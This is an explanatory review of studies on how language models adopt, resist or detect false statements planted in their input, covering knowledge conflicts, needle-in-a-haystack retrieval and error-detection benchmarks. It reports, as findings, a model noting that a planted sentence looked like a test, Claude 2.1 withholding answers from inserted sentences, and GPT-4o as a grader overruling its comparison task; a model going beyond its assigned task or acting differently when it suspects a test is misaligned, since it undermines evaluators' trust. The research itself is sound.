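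One of the team's examples shows why adopting a false statement is a poor measure of whether a model noticed it, because the task can affect whether a model repeats the statement or objects to it. A passage recommends motor oil for toothache, and a model that had to answer from the passage repeated the advice. The researchers asked GPT-4o to check whether this answer matched a reference answer, which said only that people can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the two answers.

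### One false line among true ones

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, placed a single false line among true ones. They chose 111 facts: 56 capitals, 16 currencies, 15 authors, 12 chemical symbols, nine painters and three facts about planets. Each had a plausible false version, such as Sydney instead of Canberra for the capital of Australia. The other lines were unrelated true statements, such as "Cows produce milk".

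Each model first answered the 111 questions without a text. It then answered each question in six tests, using texts of 9 and 31 lines with the false line at the beginning, middle or end. In two more tests, one for each text length, the middle line gave the true version of the fact instead.

The researchers tested whether attention makes models repeat what they read. They paired Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size, which instead update a fixed-size summary as they read. Both families were trained on the same text, so they had the same facts available to learn. The table leaves out the smallest pair, which often could not pick out the relevant line.

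| Model | Facts known without the text (of 111) | Repeats the falsehood, 9 lines | Repeats the falsehood, 31 lines | Keeps its own answer, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 41 | 99.4% | 94.6% | 2.1% |
| Mamba-370M | 54 | 77.5% | 50.8% | 20.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 27 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 2.1% |
| Mamba-790M | 97 | 91.9% | 70.9% | 21.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 3.3% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 105 | 26.4% | 29.4% | 67.6% |
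| Pythia-2.8B | 95 | 99.7% | 95.5% | 4.2% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 103 | 93.7% | 76.3% | 21.6% |

Pythia usually repeated the falsehood even when it knew the correct fact, so ignorance does not explain its high rates. On the facts that both 2.8B models knew, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 tests with 31 lines, and Mamba did so in 210. Four other attention models, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, repeated it in at least 98.8% of tests with 31 lines.

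The false statement's position made little difference to how often Pythia-2.8B repeated it. With 31 lines, the rate was 94.6% when the statement came first, 93.7% when it was in the middle and 98.2% when it came last. For Mamba-2.8B, the rates were 79.3%, 63.1% and 86.5%.

But repeating the falsehood, "Sydney", was the correct response to this test. The prompt told the models to answer only from the text, the question began "According to the text", and two worked examples gave answers that followed invented facts. A model that wrote "Canberra" had not followed the instructions.

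The test also gave models no way to show that they had noticed the falsehood. Answers were limited to 12 tokens, and an answer that named both cities counted as neither repeating the falsehood nor resisting it. The models were base models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or help users. Their behaviour is weak evidence about how a modern assistant would treat a mistake in a user's document.

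Mamba's lower rates don't show that it detected more errors. Sadi and colleagues suggest that Mamba weighs the text against its stored knowledge, and the results for different kinds of fact support this. With 31 lines, the four Mamba models in the table repeated 35% of the falsehoods about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols, but 67% of those about capitals. A book's title and its author's name, or "gold" and "Au", usually appear close together in ordinary writing, which may make such facts harder to override.

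Alternatively, Mamba may have partly lost the false line from its running summary, which has limited capacity. That would explain why it repeated the line least often when the line was in the middle. To check whether the models could read the line, the researchers gave them true statements of facts they did not know. Mamba-2.8B found the answer in 7 of 8 tests with 31 lines. This rules out a general inability to read the line, but eight facts are very few, and a line may be harder to retrieve when a stored answer competes with it.

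### Long texts and stored knowledge

With 31 lines instead of 9, seven of the eight models in the table repeated the falsehood less often. The rate fell by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the Pythia models and by 17 to 27 points for three of the Mamba models, but rose slightly for Mamba-1.4B. A longer record of true lines should make a source's one false line more believable, but any such effect was too small to offset whatever lowered the rates.

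Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, studied much longer texts. For each of two models, they selected 300 questions about people and works that the model answered consistently however they were worded. They then gave the model a passage containing a different answer, surrounded by irrelevant text of up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 120,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models gave the answer from their stored knowledge more often as the text got longer.

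These findings agree with the Pythia results on both main points, though they may seem to contradict them. Fu and colleagues' models also took most of their answers from the text, and the share from stored knowledge stayed at roughly 15% or below even at the greatest lengths. In both studies, adding unrelated text usually weakened the influence of the contrary statement. The effect on Pythia was small, but the 31 short lines in that study were also a tiny fraction of the 120,000 tokens in Fu and colleagues' study.

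Neither result means that models notice more errors in longer texts. The contrary passages in Fu and colleagues' study were not false, so there was no error to detect. The researchers built their questions from WhoQA, and Liu and Roth (2025) explain in *Conflicts in Texts* that this dataset creates conflicts between people or things with the same name. In one example, the model has correctly learned that Wang Nan is a table tennis player, and the passage correctly describes a speed skater with the same name.

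A more likely explanation is that the models failed to find the relevant information in the passage and used their stored knowledge instead. Fu and colleagues also tested STRING, a technique that changes how a model represents the distance between far-apart tokens. It helped the models find answers in long texts, but it also made them use their stored knowledge less, even when that knowledge was right and the text was irrelevant. If the models had been relying on stored knowledge because they had judged the text to be wrong, better access to the text should not have reduced that reliance.

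Extra text can also lower adoption by introducing other wrong answers. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B one passage supporting its original answer and one supporting a contrary answer, then raised the number of irrelevant passages from one to three. The share of contrary answers fell from 33.6% to 27.8%, but the share of original answers also fell, from 63.5% to 58.9%, while answers from the irrelevant passages rose from 2.6% to 13.1%. An experimenter who counted only contrary answers might conclude that the longer text had made the model harder to fool.

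The text these studies added was unrelated to the question, unlike the extra pages of a longer biography. To separate forgetting from resistance, an experimenter could take texts of every length and insert, in the same place as the falsehood, a true fact that the model can't supply on its own. If the model used the true fact equally often at every length but adopted the falsehood less often in longer texts, forgetting would not explain the drop.

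### False statements and true ones that do not apply

A true statement can also lead to a wrong answer if it concerns the wrong year or place. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared such statements with false ones, using three short texts for each of 959 multiple-choice questions. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the first text gave the correct figure, the second gave the 2016 figure as if it applied to 2015, and the third correctly gave the 2016 figure for 2016. The second text was false and the third was true, but both supported the same wrong answer.

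Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters chose from five options, one of which was "insufficient information". Unlike Sadi and colleagues, the team did not tell the models how to use the text. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer that the text supported on questions they had answered correctly without a text.

| Where the misleading text appeared | False text | True but inapplicable text |
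|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75.4% | 29.3% |
| After the correct text | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Before the correct text | 38.1% | 1.4% |

The false text misled the models in three-quarters of cases, even though no instruction required them to follow it. Explicit instructions therefore cannot explain every case in which a model adopts a false statement. But a model may still treat a text supplied with a question as the intended basis for the answer.

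These results also help to explain why earlier models resisted swapped names. Wang and colleagues also made their false texts by swapping words, replacing the answer in each correct text. But their texts are so short that they contain little else to reveal the error, whereas the mention of the Washington Monument revealed that London was wrong. The models adopted the false answers without elaborate support, just as Pythia adopted a bare line about Sydney. The studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that a falsehood needs a coherent story mainly when something else in the prompt indicates the correct answer.

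The order of the texts mattered greatly in this experiment, but across studies its effect seems to depend on both the model and the layout of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' models favoured the text that came first, which was also the one closest to the question. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to favour the first passage, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2-7B favoured later ones. Pythia and Mamba repeated a false line most often when it came last.

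Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests about 200 of the questions, whether the text applied. The models correctly answered that it did not in 62.4% of cases. But when they had to answer one of these questions with only that text, they still chose its wrong answer 20.3% of the time. OLMo-2-13B did so 62.3% of the time, and the other models between 6.9% and 18.8%.

So a model can adopt an answer from a text that it would judge inapplicable if asked directly. This doesn't show that the model detected the mismatch while answering, because it may only check whether a text applies when asked to. The judgement was also about whether the text applied, not whether it was true.

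The researchers also tested a different instruction, which told the models to use only applicable texts and to choose "insufficient information" if such texts were missing or contradicted each other. When given both the correct text and the false one, the models chose that option 44.5% of the time, up from 1.7% before. So in many cases the models could detect the contradiction but had not reported it by default.

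General caution explains only a small part of this rise. When the correct text came with the inapplicable one, which does not contradict it, the models gave the correct answer 93.8% of the time, so they chose "insufficient information" in at most 6.2% of those cases. If we treat 44.5% as a hit rate and 6.2% as a false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) is at least about 1.4. But the models failed to report more than half of the contradictions, even in two short, adjacent texts.

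### Influence that remains after a model detects an error

Reading can change a model's answers even when no particular statement in the text is responsible. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked six models 51 political questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing. GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. The shift generally grew as the models read more of the conservative texts, but with progressive texts it usually came early or not at all.

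The team then hid up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, but this did not reliably reduce the shift. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. However, a long book can argue for the same position in many other sentences, and the sentences closest in meaning to a question are not necessarily the most persuasive. These were also questions of opinion, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error. Reading a text, unlike training on it, leaves a model's stored knowledge unchanged, so the model may only be answering in keeping with what it has just read.

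An early error can also affect the rest of a model's own answer. In a second study, Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much. When asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, so the original mistakes were not lapses on facts they could otherwise recall.

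The best evidence that models can notice an error and still be influenced by it comes from reasoning problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models puzzles and problems in mathematics, science and programming, with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check these solutions before solving the problem. Most of the open models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics problems. With one wrong solution, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points on any of the four mathematics tests, and nothing on some.

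One of the puzzles asks for a way to make 24 from four given numbers. With a wrong draft in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on this puzzle fell from 78.3% to 41.6%. The models' new attempts were also more similar in structure to the draft than attempts made without it, so they had picked up part of its approach.

Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. In cases where the model itself had correctly concluded that the draft was wrong, models from the Nemotron family recovered most of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse, and the draft continued to affect its reasoning even though the model had detected and reported the error.

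This may be partly because a model can reject a solution's final answer without knowing which step caused the mistake. It can then reasonably keep some of the steps and happen to keep the faulty one. But a model that rejects 1869 as the year *Origin* was published has already found the faulty detail and only needs to supply 1859.

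## Retrieving one sentence from a long text

To use a sentence from a long document, a model must be able to find it when the answer depends on it. Retrieval tests measure this ability.

The standard retrieval test comes from Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), a program for testing models with large context windows. In LOOM-Scope's guide to the test, *NIAH*, the tester places a random statement (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with the needle at different depths and in texts of different lengths. The best-known haystack consists of essays by the investor Paul Graham, mostly about startups. Its needle is the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

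Finding a planted sentence, or "needle", differs from catching an error because the model is told what to look for. The needle also need not be false, and if it is, the model passes by repeating it. Suppose the needle wrongly dates *On the Origin of Species* to 1869, and the model is asked which year the text gives. A model that answers "1869" gets full marks, whether or not it adds that the year is wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect retrieval score while going along with every false claim in the text.

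### Sentences that seemed out of place

In 2023 Anthropic released Claude 2.1, with a context window of 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words). It did badly at retrieving the San Francisco sentence from a 470-page document, as AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* recounts. Anthropic reran the experiment and concluded that the model was reluctant to answer from a sentence unrelated to the rest of the text. Sentences that belonged in the document did not cause the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* gives another example, in which Anthropic inserted a line declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text. When a user asked about the holiday, Claude 2.1 refused to recognise it.

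Anthropic removed most of this reluctance by making the model's answer begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which raised its score from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*). The model could evidently find the sentence in most of the cases it had failed.

Anthropic's explanation is that it had trained the model not to give answers that a document doesn't support. Its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* reports that the model wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim only a third to a quarter as often as before. If this explanation is right, Claude 2.1 detected that the needle did not belong and withheld the answer. But the added line also told the model to pick out a relevant sentence first, so it may have helped the model find the needle as well as making it less likely to withhold the answer. The original refusals could help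 settle this, since a reply that mentions the sandwich without endorsing the claim shows that the model found the sentence. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* suggests that some of the failed answers may have been like this.

A model's reluctance to rely on an unsupported sentence is useful when the sentence is false. The line that raised the retrieval score could therefore also make a model more likely to repeat a planted falsehood.

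Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, both answered the question and objected to the inserted sentence. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* describes a broader test with 30 needles and two haystacks, one made of Graham's essays and the other of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. The prompt again included a line asking for the most relevant sentence. Claude 3 Opus found 99.4% of the needles overall and 98.3% in texts of 200,000 tokens.

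In one test, Claude 3 Opus had to retrieve a sentence from documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. The sentence called figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious pizza topping, according to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Claude quoted it, then added that it seemed very out of place and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention.

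The case became widely known after an Anthropic employee, Alex Albert, posted about it and VentureBeat reported the post in *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*. The answer shows that the model had compared the sentence with its surroundings and could report that the topic didn't match. The model did not say that the claim was false, and a true sentence about pizza would have been just as out of place. The question had also directed the model to that sentence, so nobody knows whether it would have made the same remark if asked for a summary. Anthropic says that such remarks occurred in "certain instances" but gives no rate.

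In one experiment in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), models had to copy a text that repeated a single word up to 10,000 times, with one odd word among them, such as "apples" in a run of "apple". Although no question had mentioned the mismatch, Claude Opus 4 sometimes remarked on it before copying the text, or asked whether to correct it, usually in texts of 2,500 words or more. Chroma's scoring slightly penalised answers that opened with such a remark and excluded those that made the remark but never attempted the copy, though both would count as successes in a test of error detection.

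The odd word in that test didn't fit the surrounding text, which made it easier to notice than an error that fits its topic, such as the incorrect year 1869 in a biography of Darwin.

### Chroma's haystacks

Chroma's main experiments tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The team kept the question and needle the same to hold the task's difficulty constant, and varied the amount of irrelevant text around them. It used eight lengths, placed the needle at eleven positions, and made the haystacks from Graham's essays or from AI research papers.

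Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and fell faster when the needle resembled the question less closely. The better models did well even on the less similar pairs when the texts were short, so the questions themselves were not too hard. But Chroma wrote the needles to match common themes of the haystacks, such as writing in the essays, so a longer haystack also contained more sentences on the needle's theme. Those sentences could explain some of the decline.

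The distractor experiments tested whether similar but incorrect sentences make the right one harder to retrieve. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer, which was to write every week. Each of the four distractors changed a detail. They gave a professor's advice, the classmate's *worst* advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text.

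Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Saying that there is no answer can be a mistake rather than a sign of care. In another of Chroma's tests, on chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 said that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although it did. All the models did better when they received only the relevant parts of the history, about 300 tokens on average.

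To test whether fitting in with the surrounding text makes a needle harder to find, Chroma put needles about writing and needles about research papers into both haystacks. In the essays, models found the research needles significantly more often than the writing needles, which matched the essays' topic. In the research papers, there was little difference. Chroma concludes that fit has no uniform effect. But the same pattern would appear if fit always made a needle harder to find and the research needles were easier to begin with. Both effects would then favor the research needles in the essays but cancel out in the papers. Two topics are too few to settle the question, as Chroma acknowledges.

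Chroma compared the original haystacks with versions whose sentences had been shuffled into random order. Across all 18 models, average performance was better on the shuffled text. This is surprising because a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent essay, so it might be expected to stand out more there. Chroma plots the difference but does not give a figure for its size or explain its cause.

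One possible explanation is the reluctance seen in Claude 2.1. A model may detect that the needle doesn't belong in a coherent essay and not use it, whereas in shuffled text every sentence is out of place. Another is that connected sentences draw attention towards one another and away from the needle. Chroma suggests that structure affects attention, but did not measure it. A connected passage about writing may also look more like an answer than the same sentences do when scattered, though this is less likely because Chroma had already searched the haystacks for other answers.

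If coherence makes models more likely to reject a sentence that doesn't belong, it should help them catch some errors, even though it lowers their retrieval scores. If it instead draws attention away from the sentence, errors should be easier to miss. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately in both kinds of haystack would help distinguish these explanations.

Chroma has a commercial interest in some of these findings. It sells software that selects relevant passages for a model to read, and that software is more valuable if models do badly with long inputs. Two of the report's three authors, Troynikov and Huber, cofounded the company. But the team published its code, so others can repeat the tests. The shuffling result also gives customers no obvious reason to buy Chroma's software.

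### Position, scattered facts and warnings against invention

Early models with long context windows often failed to use information from the middle of a text. Nelson Liu and colleagues named the problem in *Lost in the Middle* (2024), and people who tested Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023 also reported it.

Later results vary. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its needle tests. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) surrounded each relevant passage with related documents that did not contain the answer, usually totaling about 20,000 tokens. Seven older models did best when the relevant passage came early and worse the later it came. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 94% accurate when a short passage came first, but 33% accurate when it came near the end. With a long passage, accuracy fell only from 84% to 65%.

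Longer passages gave better results on average, though often not when the passage came first. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score across positions rose from 48% with the shortest passages to 73% with the longest, and GPT-4o's rose from 77% to 98%. The longest passages also repeated the answer, because they included the database rows it came from, so length alone may not explain the gain. Either way, the result is discouraging for error detection, because a wrong date is very short and normally appears only once.

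Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four newer, relatively cheap models. They inserted invented facts about the characters into a condensed version of Balzac's novels, then asked 30 questions. Some answers were in the text word for word, and others required an inference. Some questions had no answer in the text, which the model was supposed to recognise. When all the invented facts were in one paragraph, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly all the word-for-word answers wherever the paragraph was. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly in the middle of the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worst in the middle, most clearly on questions that required an inference.

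The researchers then added a warning to the prompt. It told models not to make anything up and to answer "not mentioned" if the story did not contain the answer. The table shows the warning's effect on texts that filled each model's context window.

| Model | Stated facts found, without → with warning | Missing answers recognised, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 86% → 86% |
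| GPT-5 mini | 89% → 72% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 84% → 87% |

The warning seems to have made GPT-5 mini much more likely to say that an answer was missing, but no better at telling whether it was. If we count each correctly recognised missing answer as a hit, and assume that every failure to find a stated fact was a wrong "not mentioned" answer (a false alarm), sensitivity (d′) is 1.84 without the warning and 1.86 with it, while the threshold (c) falls from 0.31 to −0.35. A request to flag anything doubtful in a document could have the same effect.

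Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also placed ten facts in the text in nine different patterns, and concluded that models can fail simply because facts are dispersed. Their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this better than their results for GPT-5 mini. Without the warning, GPT-5 mini found all ten stated facts when they were evenly spread and none when they were tightly clustered in the middle, which looks more like a weakness in the middle of the text than a problem with dispersal. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68% of stated facts when they were together in one paragraph of a full-length text, but 30% when they were evenly spread.

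Each pattern comes from a single quiz per prompt, with ten questions of each type. The researchers report a highly significant difference between GPT-5 mini's best and worst results, but the model answered all 30 questions in one response. One bad response could account for all ten failures, so the statistics overstate how certain the difference is.

### Scores of recent models

Because the best models now find single needles almost every time, developers use harder tests. The most common is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, which OpenAI developed. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the tester hides several requests in the same format, along with their replies, in a long text and asks the model to reproduce one of the replies, such as the third. The other needles act as distractors.

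OpenAI's models have improved quickly on this test. CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and 74.0% on the same ranges. Willison reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% in the longest range and 100% in the range below it.

Progress at Anthropic has been less steady. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. But the next version, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%, according to AllThings.How's summary of Anthropic's report. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at programming, so a model can improve in general and still get worse at finding things in long texts.

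Another test, GraphWalks, is somewhat closer to checking a document. It gives the model a long list of links between meaningless codes. In the first task, the model must follow the links outward from a starting code. In the second, it must name every code that links to a given one, which requires going through the entire list. The F1 score penalises both missed codes and false alarms, where the model names a wrong code. In figures from Anthropic that Agentpedia reproduces, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the second task at a million tokens. On the first task, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, where there are more links to follow.

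### From finding a sentence to finding an error

Retrieval failures are most directly relevant when a false claim contradicts something else in the text. A model that can't find Darwin's birth year when asked for it is unlikely to use it unprompted to check the date of *Origin*. Distractors should cause similar failures. A model that confuses a classmate's advice with a professor's might also confuse Darwin's birth year with someone else's, and then either miss the contradiction or report one that doesn't exist.

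Detecting a knowledge conflict depends less on finding other sentences in the text. The most relevant retrieval test is NoLiMa, which Chroma describes. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Performance on such questions drops significantly in longer texts, so length can interfere when a model has to combine a sentence with something it learned in training. However, the question gives a hint by mentioning Helsinki, which a reader checking a biography wouldn't have.

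High retrieval scores do not mean that a model will catch false claims, because it can find a sentence on request without checking whether it is true. The scores do help narrow down why a model missed an error. If GPT-6 Astra overlooked a contradiction in a text of half a million tokens, the reason would probably not be that it is generally unable to find sentences in a text that long.

An experimenter could separate the two abilities by giving a model the same biography in two requests, one asking which year the text gives for *Origin* and the other asking whether anything in the text is wrong. A model that answers "1869" to the first and reports no error in the second can retrieve the sentence, so it must be failing either to check it or to report the result.

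## Finding planted errors as documents grow longer

When a user asks a model to check a document, following the instructions means reporting errors, so that can't explain a missed error as it could when the user asked for a summary or for text to paste. If the model still misses more errors in longer documents, it is either detecting fewer of them or flagging them less readily.

Researchers first studied this with claims about a long text. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues published NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about recent novels, one true and one false. The model had to judge both claims with the whole novel in its prompt. Human readers found this easy, but the best model at the time, GPT-4o, got both right for only 55.8% of pairs. The prompt, however, specified which claim to check, whereas a proofreader has to find the false statement among thousands of others.

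Later tests put the error inside the text. Most of them used models from 2024 and 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The differences between conditions are more informative.

### The same error in a longer text

To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to keep the error the same while the text around it grows. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team made two copies of each answer and inserted a false statement in one and a similar true statement at the same place in the other. A second set used harmful and harmless phrases instead. The reward model had to rate the copy with the true or harmless insertion higher.

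The true insertion matters because any added sentence can interrupt a text, and without it a model might pick the right copy just by penalising the interruption. Comparing two copies also removes the need for a flagging threshold, since the model only has to prefer one copy slightly.

GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It also did worse when the error was in the middle of the answer, as in the "lost in the middle" results from retrieval tests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier, which outputs a score instead of text, lost less accuracy as length increased, though it did best on errors near the end. Attention dilution should affect both models, so it can't explain on its own why length hurt mainly GPT-4o.

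According to the paper, the number of insertions rose with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, which would put eight errors in an 8,000-token answer. But the number of test pairs suggests that each pair contained only one error, and that an 8,000-token answer supplied eight pairs with the error in different places. The 100 requests would then give 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3,600 pairs for each kind of error, or 7,200 in all, which is exactly the published total. The results by position also make more sense with one error per text. If that was the design, GPT-4o had to find a single false sentence in up to eight times as much text, so its fall in accuracy is less surprising than if longer texts had contained more errors to find.

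Tied scores could also explain some of the fall. In the main benchmark, GPT-4o picked the best answer 60.9% of the time when it was given all the candidates together, but 41.1% when it scored each one separately. Models that write out their scores often give two answers the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. If GPT-4o scored the two copies separately in the error test, a single false sentence might lower the score of a short answer but not of a long one, even if GPT-4o detected it in both.

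*Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) controlled the surrounding text more strictly. The texts consisted of simple artificial sentences such as "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy". The model also received a statement that conflicted with them, such as "Mary is not rich", and had to name the lines that contradicted it. Sileo started with texts of at least 2,048 sentences (about 25,000 tokens) and removed irrelevant sentences at random, so the same contradiction appeared in texts as short as eight sentences. Theorem-proving software confirmed that every line the model had to find was necessary for the contradiction.

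All the sentences in these texts use the same few names and properties, so a model can't filter out the irrelevant ones by topic. When Sileo replaced the irrelevant sentences with ones from Paul Graham's essays, the usual filler in retrieval tests, the task became much easier, as we would expect if similar sentences compete for attention. With the similar sentences and two lines to find, no model scored above 20% at 1,024 sentences, although all of them had near-perfect scores on ordinary needle tests of at least 32,000 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to share words with the statement.

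In another version, Sileo hid the contradicted statement among the other sentences and asked models which lines contradicted each other. This task is closer to proofreading, and models found it much harder, even with the essay sentences as filler. Much of the difficulty of proofreading may therefore come from not knowing which statement to check. The study can't show how often models raise false alarms, because every text contained a contradiction and the prompt gave the number of lines to find.

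In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu gave models pairs of Japanese design documents that should agree with each other. They planted two inconsistencies in one document of each pair, for example by changing the process ID "execute" to "execution". The number stayed at two as the documents grew. The table shows the share of planted inconsistencies that each model found.

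| Length in Japanese characters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| 2,500–4,000 | 70% | 88% | 91% |
| 4,000–5,000 | 56% | 83% | 89% |
| 5,000–6,000 | 13% | 48% | 47% |
| 6,000–7,000 | 8% | 14% | 33% |

Fukuda and colleagues found that GPT-4o's hit rate changed little up to 5,000 characters and then fell by almost half. The models had to convert the documents from spreadsheets into another format before checking them, and some information disappeared in this step. The conversion could explain such a sudden fall in fairly short texts, for instance if there was a limit on how much a model could write at once. However, models also missed inconsistencies when all the information had survived. The team used only five pairs of documents at each length and did not measure false alarms in the longer ones.

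### Clean documents and false alarms

ContraDoc, a dataset by Li, Raheja and Kumar, has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 without any. The documents average about 37 sentences. In one, a woman donates her kidney to a stranger in one sentence and to a close friend in another.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to say whether each document contradicted itself and, if so, to quote the contradictory sentences. GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the flawed documents and 39.9% of the clean ones. Llama 3.2-90B flagged 61.6% of the flawed documents and 25.4% of the clean ones. By these rates, the two models were almost equally good at telling flawed documents from clean ones (d′ of 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Llama), although the researchers call GPT-4o the stronger model. GPT-4o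 had a lower threshold for flagging a document (c of −0.23, against 0.18 for Llama).

A model can correctly judge that a document contains an error without finding the planted one. GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6% of the flawed documents, and in nearly a quarter it flagged an error without quoting that sentence.

The team also joined pairs of flawed documents to make texts twice as long with two errors each. GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of these and Llama 58.6%. If the two halves had triggered flags independently, each as often as it did alone, the rates would have been about 94% and 85%. The extra text therefore made detection harder, and Llama flagged a slightly smaller share of the joined documents than of the single ones, despite the second error.

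GPT-4o quoted 35.1% of the planted sentences in the joined documents, down from 53.6% in the originals, and never quoted both planted sentences from the same document. Most of this drop occurred because GPT-4o usually stopped after reporting one contradiction. The researchers had prompted it to quote sentences that contradict each other, and it usually quoted two, which is enough for one contradiction. When they deleted the quoted sentences and asked again until the model found nothing more, GPT-4o quoted 57.6% of the planted sentences in the joined documents and 63.4% in the originals. A model that stops after reporting one error can therefore seem to miss far more in a long document than it would if the user kept asking.

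The clean documents stayed at their original length, so this comparison can't show whether doubling the text also raises the false-alarm rate. A study of stories gives some evidence on this.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted plot holes in old stories. They had a language model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so that the ending contradicted the beginning. People checked the results. The main set has 207 flawed and 207 unedited stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 97 flawed and 103 unedited stories, averaging 2,703 words.

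Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether there was a plot hole for 76% of the shorter stories, the same as a group of English students, and for 56% of the longer ones. The accuracy of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 70% to 61%. About half of the stories in each set had no plot hole, so guessing would give about 50%.

The two sets differ in genre as well as length. The short stories include myths, legends and historical fiction, while the long ones are all fairy tales from another collection. Models sometimes treated magical events as plot holes, which could be a bigger problem in the fairy-tale set. They also misread bluffing characters and lost track of who was still alive. The students rarely made such mistakes, and most of their errors came from overlooking details.

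False alarms may have increased too. Sclar and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on unedited stories, with a second pass to verify each plot hole. It reported plot holes in 14% of the short stories and in 31% of 200 tales from the collection that supplied the long stories. Some of these may be real inconsistencies in the originals.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted contradictions in sets of documents like those a search tool might retrieve for a model. They left 37% of the 1,867 sets clean. For most of the contradictions, a language model chose a statement, reversed it and wrote a paragraph continuing from the reversed version. When asked simply whether the documents conflicted, Claude 3 Sonnet caught 29.6% of the contradictions and Llama 3.3-70B caught 53.5%. The published precision figures imply false-alarm rates of about 5% and 8%,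 so these models were much more cautious about reporting contradictions than the two that Tan and colleagues tested on ContraDoc.

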